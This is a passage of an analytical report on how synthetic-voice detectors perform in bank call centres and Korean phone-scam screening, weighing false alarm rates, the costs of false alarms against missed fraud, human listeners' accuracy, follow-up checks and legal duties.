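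The closest figure to a false alarm rate for ARCAS is its accuracy in the ASVspoof 5 contest, which was at least 99.69% in each of 12 codec and telephone conditions. Its false alarm rate could still have been above 0.3%, because about four in five of the contest's clips are synthetic. If a condition had that mixture and all the errors fell on genuine speech, ARCAS would have flagged 1.5% of genuine clips and still reached 99.69%.

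### What Nuance tells its customers

Vendors seldom publish how many customers they wrongly reject to reach a high detection rate, but Nuance, which Microsoft owns, does. Its Gatekeeper product verifies callers by voice, combining scores for whether the voice matches the customer's, is synthetic, comes from a loudspeaker, or matches a known fraudster's. Nuance's undated *Synthetic speech detection performance considerations* gives two examples of how organizations set up Gatekeeper.

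| | IT help desk | Investment banking |
|---|---|---|
| Human impostors accepted | 1% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic speech detected | 50% | 99% |
| Played-back recordings detected | 50% | 95% |
| Known fraudsters detected | 0% | 95% |
| Genuine customers rejected | 1% | 8% |

The 8% counts rejections by the whole system, not just by the synthetic-speech detector. The bank's settings are stricter on every line, and Nuance doesn't break down how many rejections each one causes, but customers experience the total. In a million calls with 1,000 synthetic callers, the bank's settings would catch 490 more synthetic callers than the help desk's and reject about 70,000 more genuine customers, or 143 for each extra synthetic caller caught.

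Those figures are example targets, not measurements. Nuance claims more generally that its two latest versions detect at least 90% of synthetic speech while rejecting 2% to 10% of genuine callers, usually from two to 15 seconds of speech. Audio varies so much between customers that Nuance rarely keeps the factory settings, and its engineers instead adjust the software using each customer's own calls. This lowers the equal error rate by about 20%, for example from 5% to 4%. The Podonos results at default thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how a carefully installed product performs, which could be better or worse.

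Nuance also lists causes of alarms on real calls, including cheap Bluetooth headsets, speakerphones, internet calls with heavy compression, hold music, recorded greetings and automated menus. It argues that these alarms aren't false, since the detector has correctly found sound that isn't natural speech. This is fair for hold music and recorded greetings, but not for headsets or compressed lines, where the caller is a live person and the bank has still sent a genuine customer for extra checks. A vendor that counts these alarms as correct can report a very low false alarm rate while inconveniencing many genuine callers.

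According to Nuance, the threat from synthetic speech had yet to materialise across billions of calls on which its customers had authenticated callers by voice, and fraudsters mostly targeted accounts without a stored voiceprint. It warned that a fraud team that used the synthetic-speech score to find leads might get many alerts but "virtually zero true fraud alerts". This warning is some of the best evidence available on precision in the field, because Nuance sells the detector and had a strong commercial reason not to publish it. However, Nuance gave no counts to support the warning, and voice cloning has spread since it trained the versions described.

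Nuance recommends that customers who test its product with cloned voices include at least 25 different people. Even if the detector caught all 25 clones, its miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the test would not measure false alarms.

### Alarms on live calls

The table lists the few published counts from live calls. It separates three kinds of alarm that press coverage often mixes together: alarms for a synthetic voice, for a conversation that resembles a scam, and for a voice that matches a known criminal's.

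| Deployment | What raises an alarm | Calls screened | Alarms | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender at a bank, 2024 | Synthetic voice | Over 1.7 million | About 960 | Not published |
| Pindrop's customers, 2024 | Synthetic voice | 130 million | About 430,000 | Not published |
| KT, first two months of service, 2025 | Scam-like conversation | Not published | 1,528 | 392 |
| KT, first half of 2025 | Scam-like conversation | 14.6 million | Not published | Not published |
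| LG Uplus, 2025 | Scam-like conversation or synthetic voice | Not published | About 5,500 a month | Not published |
| Three Korean carriers, to September 2026 | Match with a known criminal's voice | Not published | 5,782 | Not published |

Only one row has confirmed cases, and it concerns scam conversations. No row gives the number of genuine callers flagged as synthetic.

### Reality Defender at a bank

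Reality Defender's *How a Global Bank Defends Contact Centers Against Deepfake Threats* describes an unnamed bank that screened calls from its US and Latin American operations. The software analysed over 1.7 million calls in 2024 and found about 960 with a synthetic voice, or one in 1,770. It sent results to about 600 customer-facing staff.

If the 960 alarms include everything the software flagged, and not just what analysts later upheld, the false alarm rate was at most 0.056% of calls. That is about a thousandth of the 53.7% that Podonos measured for the same company, a rate that would have given the bank over 900,000 alarms. The bank and Podonos can't have used the same software at the same threshold on similar audio. The bank's system gave analysts a risk score for each file instead of a verdict of real or fake, so it could have used a much higher threshold than the public service's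 default.

A high threshold would also explain why there were so few alarms, but it would make the detector miss more synthetic voices. If one call in 1,000 had a synthetic voice, there were 1,700 such calls, and the software caught at most 960 of them, or 56%. Either synthetic callers were rarer than that at this bank, or the detector missed a large share of them. The case study doesn't show which, because it doesn't report the number of confirmed cases, false alarms or missed calls. If the false alarm rate was 0.05%, about 850 of the 960 alarms came from genuine customers and 110 from synthetic voices. At 0.005%, only 85 came from genuine customers.

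Pindrop's detector flagged 0.33% of calls as synthetic in the same year, six times the share at this bank. In its lowest quarter, it flagged 0.12% of calls as synthetic or replayed, whereas it flagged 6.2% of genuine clips on the Podonos test. For both companies, live false alarm rates per call seem far lower than benchmark rates per clip. The most likely reason is a stricter threshold in live use, but we don't have the detection rate at that threshold.

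Individual agents would also have seen few alarms, an average of 1.6 a year for each of the 600 staff if each alarm went to one agent. An agent who sees a warning once every seven or eight months has little chance to learn from experience whether to believe it.

### Phone companies in South Korea

South Korea has the largest public deployment of live call screening, but most of it checks for scams rather than synthetic voices. The Asia Business Daily reported in February 2026 that the government was urging people to use the services of Samsung and the country's three mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, all of which analyse the content of calls. SK Telecom added its version to its calling app in December 2025, according to Financial News' *SKT* (2025). This software analyses words, so it can't mistake a human voice for a synthetic one. Its mistakes are still relevant because it has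 the same base-rate problem as synthetic-voice detectors and serves the same customers.

KT's figures are the fullest. Its service raised 1,528 alerts at its "caution" and "danger" levels in its first two months, from 22 January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that 392 of them, about a quarter, either came from numbers on the police blacklist or involved someone impersonating prosecutors or police. KT acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debt collection, but claimed 90.3% accuracy. If that meant 90.3% of alerts were correct, about 1,380 calls would have been scams, but KT confirmed only 392. The true precision lies somewhere between a quarter and 90.3%, since some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably scams that nobody had reported.

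Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection* reports an accuracy of 91.6% for the first half of 2025, when KT analysed 14.6 million calls. This can't be the share of all calls that the software judged correctly, because the other 8.4% would be 1.2 million mistakes, far more than the pace of alerts earlier in the year would allow. A rough alert rate can be derived from KT's estimate that it prevented losses of 71 billion won. For the first two months, KT calculated prevented losses by multiplying the confirmed cases by an average loss of 41 million won. If it used the same method for the half-year, it confirmed about 1,700 cases. If these were again a quarter of all alerts, there were about 6,800 alerts, or one for every 2,200 calls, and false alarms came to at most 0.03% of calls.

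That would be a very good false alarm rate, yet at least a quarter and perhaps as many as three-quarters of alerts could still be false, depending on how one counts the unconfirmed ones. The rate also doesn't carry over to voice detection. A scam caller who claims to be a prosecutor and asks for a bank transfer uses words that ordinary callers almost never do, whereas a synthetic voice may differ from a human one only in faint traces that a phone line can remove.

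KT added a detector for synthetic voices on 30 July 2025, along with one that compares callers with recordings of known criminals. KT cited an earlier voice authentication service at the National Health Insurance Service's call centre as evidence that the synthetic-voice detector was reliable, but gave no error rates. The third version followed in November 2026. *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬* (차, 2026) reports that this version also analyses a caller's speed and tone of speech, and shows customers why it issued a warning. The explanation should help customers tell a warning about the voice from one about the conversation. KT has not published separate figures for either kind of warning.

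The "dangerous voice" alerts in the table come from the comparison with known criminals. All three carriers now offer it, and it had produced 5,782 alerts by September 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다*. A correct alert usually means that the caller is a real person, so it isn't evidence about synthetic speech. The article mentions false alarms as a concern but gives no count of them. Reported phone scams in Korea fell by 40%, from 20,900 to 12,554, in the year to September 2026. The government was running a broad campaign against such fraud at the time, so the fall can't be credited to the detectors, and it doesn't show how many ordinary calls they flagged.

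LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, according to GSMA. Both figures cover a system that looks for scam conversations and cloned voices, and LG Uplus doesn't report the two separately. Without knowing how many calls the system screens, we can't tell whether 5,500 detections amount to one call in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

One of the company's false alarms used to end with a pop-up, but it can now also reach the customer's bank and relatives. Since October 2026 the company has passed its alerts to Woori Bank, which uses them to monitor for suspicious transactions, according to 김 (2026), in *LGU+, 우리은행과 보이스피싱 막는다…'익시오' 위험정보 실시간 연계*. In November it began texting family members whom the customer has registered in advance, according to 정 (2026), in *LG유플러스, 보이스피싱 의심땐 가족에 문자로 알린다*.

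On 4 December 2026 Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association also adopted a common standard, which measures whether software can find a watermark, a hidden mark that a voice generator adds to its output, after noise or poor sound quality has damaged the audio. *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다* (박, 2026) reports that the association hopes this will speed up work against phone scams. The standard will help only with generators that add a mark. If a criminal uses one that doesn't, only an ordinary detector, with its usual false alarms, can flag the voice.

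The Korean services analyse calls on the phone itself to protect privacy, which makes their false alarms hard to count. LG Uplus trained only on transcripts of its app users' calls until August 2026, when it began to collect audio from customers who agree, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*. Without recordings, a carrier could still have its app ask customers after each synthetic-voice warning whether they had been talking to someone they knew. Three hundred answers would be enough to estimate the share of warnings that were false alarms of this kind to within about six percentage points.

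## What does a false alarm cost, and what should follow an alarm?

How much harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how the bank responds. Calling a customer back on a known number takes a few minutes, while freezing the account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. A bank can therefore have good reason to call back everyone its detector flags without having good reason to hang up on any of them.

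### What genuine callers lose

In the running example, a two-minute check on each of the 9,990 flagged genuine customers takes 333 hours of the customers' time and the same amount of the agents' time. If one in 20 gives up instead, about 500 people hang up without doing what they called to do.

Waiting for a check can be a greater burden than the check itself. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by phone for three days while it ran anti-fraud checks. It said that people whose claims looked suspicious would have to prove their identity at an office. Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports from an internal document that two of more than 110,000 claims had a high probability of being fraudulent. Retirement claims took 25% longer to process. The checks looked for all kinds of fraud, so the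 results don't measure how well a voice detector works, but they show that a hold can affect far more people than the flags do. Fewer than 1% of claims were flagged, while the hold delayed every claim, about 55,000 for each likely fraud. The agency soon changed the policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

Freezing accounts automatically after an alarm can lock legitimate customers out of their money, as happened at Bank of America. During the pandemic the bank paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards, and many cardholders reported fraudulent transactions. Between September 2020 and June 2021 (CFPB, 2022), it handled those reports with an automated filter that froze accounts based on a simple set of flags. According to *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection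 Bureau (CFPB), the filter harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders, some of whom waited on hold for hours every day for weeks to get their money back. Two regulators fined the bank $225 million in total and ordered it to compensate customers. The filter didn't analyse voices, but a bank that froze accounts on a voice alarm alone would repeat the mistake.

Frequent false alarms can also teach staff to ignore warnings, the "cry wolf" effect that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes, but the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warnings whether or not the warnings were highly reliable, and cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false alarm rates. Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough to make agents act on the alarms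 that remain.

### What a missed synthetic caller costs

The largest recent loss was at Fideuram, a private bank that is part of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Fraudsters stole €95 million, and about €36 million is still missing, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, then a phone call in which the cloned voice of a senior lawyer confirmed the instruction. A detector on the bank's customer line would not have screened that call. The case also shows a weakness in informal checks, because the fraudsters themselves supplied the chairman's second confirmation.

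Ordinary losses are far smaller. South Africans lost 2.4 billion rand to digital banking crime in 2025 in more than 110,000 incidents, or just under 22,000 rand each, according to ITWeb's *The next voice that robs your bank* (2026), a press release from the company Untapped AI. Those incidents cover digital crime in general, and KT's average loss of 41 million won per phone scam includes scams by callers who used their own voices. A bank would do better to use its own fraud losses and count only the part that an alarm could have prevented.

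### When acting on an alarm pays

Suppose a caller's score gives a probability *p* that the voice is synthetic. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a genuine caller, and *S* the average loss that acting prevents when the caller is synthetic. Acting on everyone with that score costs (1 − *p*)*C* per call and saves *pS*, so it pays when *pS* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, that is

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*S*

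The left side is the odds after the alarm, which equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before it. Dividing by the odds before the alarm gives the rule:

act when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (genuine calls / synthetic calls)

The fixed threshold in ASVspoof 5 came from the same rule, with the contest's assumed costs and mixture of clips.

Some invented costs show how much the response to an alarm matters. As in an earlier example, 300 of the bank's 1,000 synthetic callers are fraudsters. Each would take €2,000 on average, counting attempts that would fail anyway, so missing a synthetic caller costs €600 on average. Calling back costs €3 in staff time and the customer's patience, and stops 95% of the frauds, which saves €570 per synthetic caller. Ending the call stops all the frauds but costs €100 per genuine customer, because some will miss an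 urgent payment or move to another bank.

| Response | Cost / saving | Ratio needed at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call back | €3 / €570 | 0.5 | 5 | 53 | 0.5% |
| End the call, if the alternative is to do nothing | €100 / €600 | 17 | 167 | 1,667 | 14% |
| End the call, if the alternative is to call back | €97 / €30 | 320 | 3,230 | 32,330 | 76% |

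At a base rate of 1 synthetic caller in 1,000, an alarm from the bank's detector, which has a likelihood ratio of 99, means the caller is 9% likely to be synthetic. That is far more than enough to justify calling back, but not enough to justify hanging up. Over the million calls, calling back after alarms costs about €30,000 for genuine callers and prevents €564,000 in losses. Hanging up prevents €594,000 in losses but costs €999,000.

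The third row matters most in practice, because a bank that can end a call can usually call back as well. Compared with calling back, hanging up prevents only the additional 5% of frauds that a call back would miss. This saves €30 per synthetic caller but costs each genuine customer €97 more. Hanging up is therefore better than calling back only if the alarm's likelihood ratio is at least 3,230, and showing that a detector meets that threshold takes nearly 10,000 genuine calls without a false alarm.

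Hanging up might not be justified even when the bank is certain that a voice is synthetic. Seven in ten of these synthetic callers are honest, such as AI assistants and people who speak through a device. If turning one of them away also costs €100, hanging up costs an average of €70 per synthetic caller. Calling back costs €2 for the honest ones and €30 for the frauds that get past it, so calling back is cheaper with these numbers.

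Vendors are nevertheless building products that hang up. Untapped AI announced on ITWeb two US patent applications for technology that would end a call as soon as it detects a cloned or altered voice. With the running example's error rates, such a product would cut off ten genuine customers for every synthetic caller.

Under the rule, how precisely a bank needs to know its base rate depends on how it responds to an alarm. Calling back after an alarm with a ratio of 99 is worthwhile as long as more than one caller in about 18,800 is synthetic, so a rough estimate is enough. Ending the call is worthwhile, even compared with doing nothing, only if more than one caller in about 595 is synthetic. Few banks can measure their base rate well enough to be sure of that.

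### Adding a second signal

Suppose 80% of the synthetic callers ring from a number that the account has never used, and only 4% of genuine callers do. An unfamiliar number then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If it is independent of the detector's alarm, the bank can multiply the ratios:

odds = (1/999) × 99 × 20 ≈ 2 to 1, or about 66%

Counting callers gives the same answer. The detector flags 990 synthetic callers, 792 of them with unfamiliar numbers, and 9,990 customers, 400 of them with unfamiliar numbers. Flagged callers with familiar numbers are only 2% likely to be synthetic, but they include 198 synthetic voices. A bank that acted only on flagged calls from unfamiliar numbers would avoid most of its false alarms, but it would also ignore a fifth of the synthetic callers that the detector had caught.

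The multiplication fails if something makes both signals appear in the same genuine calls. A customer on holiday may ring through an internet calling app, so the bank sees an unfamiliar number and the detector receives heavily compressed speech. The calculation should use the second signal's ratio among calls that have already raised an alarm. If 40% of the wrongly flagged customers had unfamiliar numbers, instead of 4%, that ratio would be 2 and the probability only 17%.

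Two voice detectors are especially likely to share mistakes, because they analyse the same audio.

A matching voiceprint should never cancel an alarm for a synthetic voice, because a clone is designed to pass speaker verification. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a forensic voice examiner compared genuine and fake recordings of four Czech public figures with trusted recordings of the same people. The software's likelihood ratios for "same speaker" ranged from 3.1 to 388 for genuine speech. Two of the four full clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs scored 14.9 and 32.7, within that range. The examiner did not raise possible synthesis for either, despite knowing that some recordings were fake.

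### The agent's ear

An agent can listen to the flagged caller and decide whether the voice is real, which costs almost nothing. Warren, Tucker and colleagues, in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (2024), tested how accurately people make this judgement. They asked 1,212 people in the US, all native English speakers, to label 20 clips each as human or computer-generated. Three people heard each clip, and the majority decided the label. Across three collections of fakes, listeners wrongly called 3% to 23% of genuine clips synthetic and missed 24% to 38% of the synthetic ones.

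The researchers also trained four detectors and compared their average performance with the listeners' on each clip. The table, calculated from their counts for 3,400 clips from ASVspoof 2021, half of them genuine, shows how much a listener's verdict of "synthetic" adds.

| Clips | Genuine clips that listeners called synthetic | Synthetic clips that listeners called synthetic | Likelihood ratio |
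|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 of 1,700 (15%) | 1,147 of 1,700 (67%) | 4.6 |
| Flagged by the average detector | 108 of 483 (22%) | 977 of 1,424 (69%) | 3.1 |
| Not flagged | 140 of 1,217 (12%) | 170 of 276 (62%) | 5.4 |

Listeners wrongly suspected genuine speech about twice as often when the detector had also flagged it, so the two share some of their mistakes. Listeners' judgments are therefore least useful after an alarm, which is when a bank would ask for them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fake, and contrasts it with the work of Warren and colleagues, who stress the differences between people and detectors.

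If the ratio of 3.1 held for the bank's agents, a flagged caller who also sounded synthetic to the agent would be about 23% likely to be synthetic. The agents would wrongly clear 311 of the 990 synthetic callers the detector caught, and would still suspect about 2,230 genuine customers. The real figures would probably be worse, because the ratio comes from the majority judgment of three people who had headphones and no other task, while an agent judges alone while serving a customer.

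Listening is even less useful against newer synthetic voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements in an online game. They called 71.2% of the synthetic clips fake and 35.9% of the genuine ones, so they were about 2.0 times as likely to call a synthetic clip fake as a genuine one, down from 2.7 times in the 2021 version of the game. The ratio was about 1.7 for commercial voice generators, the kind criminals can most easily rent. Players got feedback after every clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15.

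*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the calls this report covers. The researchers wrote four scam scripts, had two men and two synthetic voices each perform some of them both calmly and urgently, and asked 22 people to judge the 16 clips. Accuracy was 37.5%, which is below chance only because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The firmer result is that their measure of how well listeners separated human from synthetic voices was close to zero, so a listener's opinion would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and add no evidence. The most common verdict was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners trusted voices that paused and said "um", which the synthetic voices also did.

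The study used only four voices, so one unusually convincing generator or one stiff reader could have skewed the results. But carelessness alone doesn't explain the listeners' errors. Many were very confident, and the 41% who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes still misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group.

Specialists have trouble too. Malinka and colleagues also gave their listening test to two of the three forensic voice examiners who routinely do this work in the Czech Republic. One labelled all 16 genuine Czech sentences correctly but caught only four of the 16 sentences in the full ElevenLabs clones. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. In effect, they applied different thresholds to the same weak evidence. Neither was very confident in any wrong answer, so a bank that asked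 its agents how sure they were might be able to discard the least confident answers. However, Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were often confident in their wrong answers.

### What an alarm does to a listener

Those listeners judged clips without seeing an alarm. An agent who has just seen one may become more suspicious of every caller. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes that warnings might lead people to call authentic clips fake more often without helping them spot deepfakes.

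Most of the experiments used video. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants learned that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, and then had to find it. Only one was fake. Of those who chose a single video, 39.3% picked the deepfake, compared with 20% for guessing. The other 60.7% picked a genuine video, even though the warning was accurate.

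Specific warnings work better than general ones, but they don't remove a fake's influence entirely. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a fake confession. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not change how many people believed the video was fake, while a warning about that particular video did. The confession still influenced the judgements of people who believed the warning. An agent could accept that a voice is synthetic and still be influenced by the caller's story of a stolen card and a sick child.

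Other cues don't reliably help listeners detect synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), contextual cues about how far to trust a recording had no significant effect on detection. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) concludes that controlled experiments are still needed to test whether a detector's output improves human judgement and whether people rely on it appropriately.

Warren and colleagues warn that if a bank trains its agents to listen for flaws in the audio, they could miss fewer fakes but turn away more real customers. An automatic check after each alarm avoids this because the agent never has to judge the voice.

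### Checks that do not depend on the voice

The best follow-up to an alarm uses evidence that a voice generator can't produce and that doesn't depend on call quality. Each of the usual checks has weaknesses and excludes some people.

| Check | What the caller must do | How a criminal could pass | Who may struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call back to the number on file | Answer and talk | Divert the customer's calls or take over the number | Deaf customers, and people who type to speak and need time to reply |
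| Code by text message | Read the code and repeat or key it in | Phone the customer and talk them into revealing it | People without a mobile phone, and some with sight, memory or movement difficulties |
| Approval in the bank's app | Unlock the phone and confirm | Persuade the customer to approve, or register another phone | People without a smartphone, and blind users if the app works badly with screen readers |
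| Device and line signals | Nothing | Use the customer's own phone or a convincing copy of its details | Customers with a new phone, or who call through a relay service |
| Visit to a branch | Travel with identity documents | Forge the documents | People who can't travel easily |

A call back is a reliable check only if the bank places the call itself, using a number that it held before the original call and that nobody has changed recently. In the Fideuram case, the criminals placed the confirming call.

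Approval in the app is usually the easiest check for a customer who uses a speech device, since it requires no speech. A call back is probably easier for a blind customer who uses an ordinary phone. A bank therefore needs at least two checks and should let customers choose between them in advance, because offering the choice during a suspicious call would let a criminal pick the weaker one.

Branch visits should be the last resort. When the Social Security Administration required people without an online code to change their bank details in person, a disability policy director at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities told Nextgov/FCW that many of them live far from an office and have trouble reaching one.

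*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* recommends adding other kinds of evidence, including a device's signed proof that it recorded live sound and "personhood credentials", which prove that a human is present. A bank can't introduce either on its own, because phone makers and networks would have to support them. Even with that support, a human fraudster would pass a personhood test, and an honest caller who uses a speech device might fail a test for live sound.

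### Legal duties

The law in several places limits what a bank may do after an alarm. In the United States, regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require businesses open to the public, including banks, to respond to calls from a telecommunications relay service as they do to other calls. In the most familiar kind of relay call, a customer types and an assistant reads the words aloud. The assistant's voice can't match the customer's voiceprint, and a bank that hung up for that reason would break the rule. Automated menus must also work in real time for relay users, which matters if a detector in the menu can end a call. The regulations also require businesses to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers, such as accepting another proof of identity from someone who uses a speech device, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service.

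In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. It also prohibits treating someone unfavourably because of something arising from a disability, unless the provider can show that the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim or that it could not reasonably have known of the disability. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably be about whether the response was proportionate. A short extra check is much easier to justify than a locked account. The same proportionality test covers a rule that applies to everyone but puts people of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, which could happen if a detector flagged South Asian accents more often.

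The European Accessibility Act has applied to consumer banking since June 2025. It requires identification and security methods that disabled customers can perceive, operate and understand, so it covers the check that follows an alarm.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Automatically freezing an account would almost certainly count as a significant effect, but dropping a call might not if the customer can call again. Adding a human reviewer may not avoid the rule if the reviewer always follows the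 score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The GDPR also restricts companies' use of biometric data to uniquely identify people. Speaker verification and matching against the voices of known criminals both do this, so they generally need explicit consent or another specific exception. A detector that only tests whether a machine made the sound does not identify anyone, so it probably falls outside the restriction. But a caller's voice is still personal data, and a bank needs a lawful reason to store clips of flagged callers.

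US payment law also requires a bank to investigate promptly and reasonably when a customer reports an error on an electronic transfer. The CFPB's case against Bank of America rested partly on the bank's use of a filter instead of an investigation. A synthetic-voice alarm could be one piece of evidence in such an investigation but couldn't replace it.

### Screen every call, or only risky requests?

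Screening every call catches criminals early, including those whose bots map automated menus and never ask for a transfer. It also lets the bank measure its normal flag rate, which it needs to notice a rise.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what the caller asks for. Suppose a synthetic caller who asks for a balance costs the bank an average of €6 in later fraud, instead of €600. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a €3 call back is then justified only if the alarm's likelihood ratio is at least 500, which the detector's usual alarm doesn't reach.

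For large transfers, by contrast, the bank should call back everyone who requests one, whatever the detector's score. If one in 100 of these callers is synthetic and each synthetic caller would cost the bank €50,000, a caller who raises no alarm still has about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being synthetic. The expected loss is then €5.10, more than the €3 cost of calling back. If the detector caught only 60% of synthetic voices, as might happen with an unfamiliar generator, the expected loss would be about €200. The detector could still help the bank decide which customers get a second, more demanding check before the money leaves.

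Most requests fall between these two, and the alarm is useful for them. A bank can run the detector silently on every call and use the score only when the caller asks for something a criminal would want, such as a new password or a changed phone number. Genuine customers who call about their balance then never learn that the detector flagged them. Warren and colleagues also describe another aim, which is to stop automated calls from clogging the bank's lines. A bank that worries more about this would act earlier in the call, but it could send suspected machines to a slower queue or a text channel, where a wrongly flagged customer would lose time but not access.
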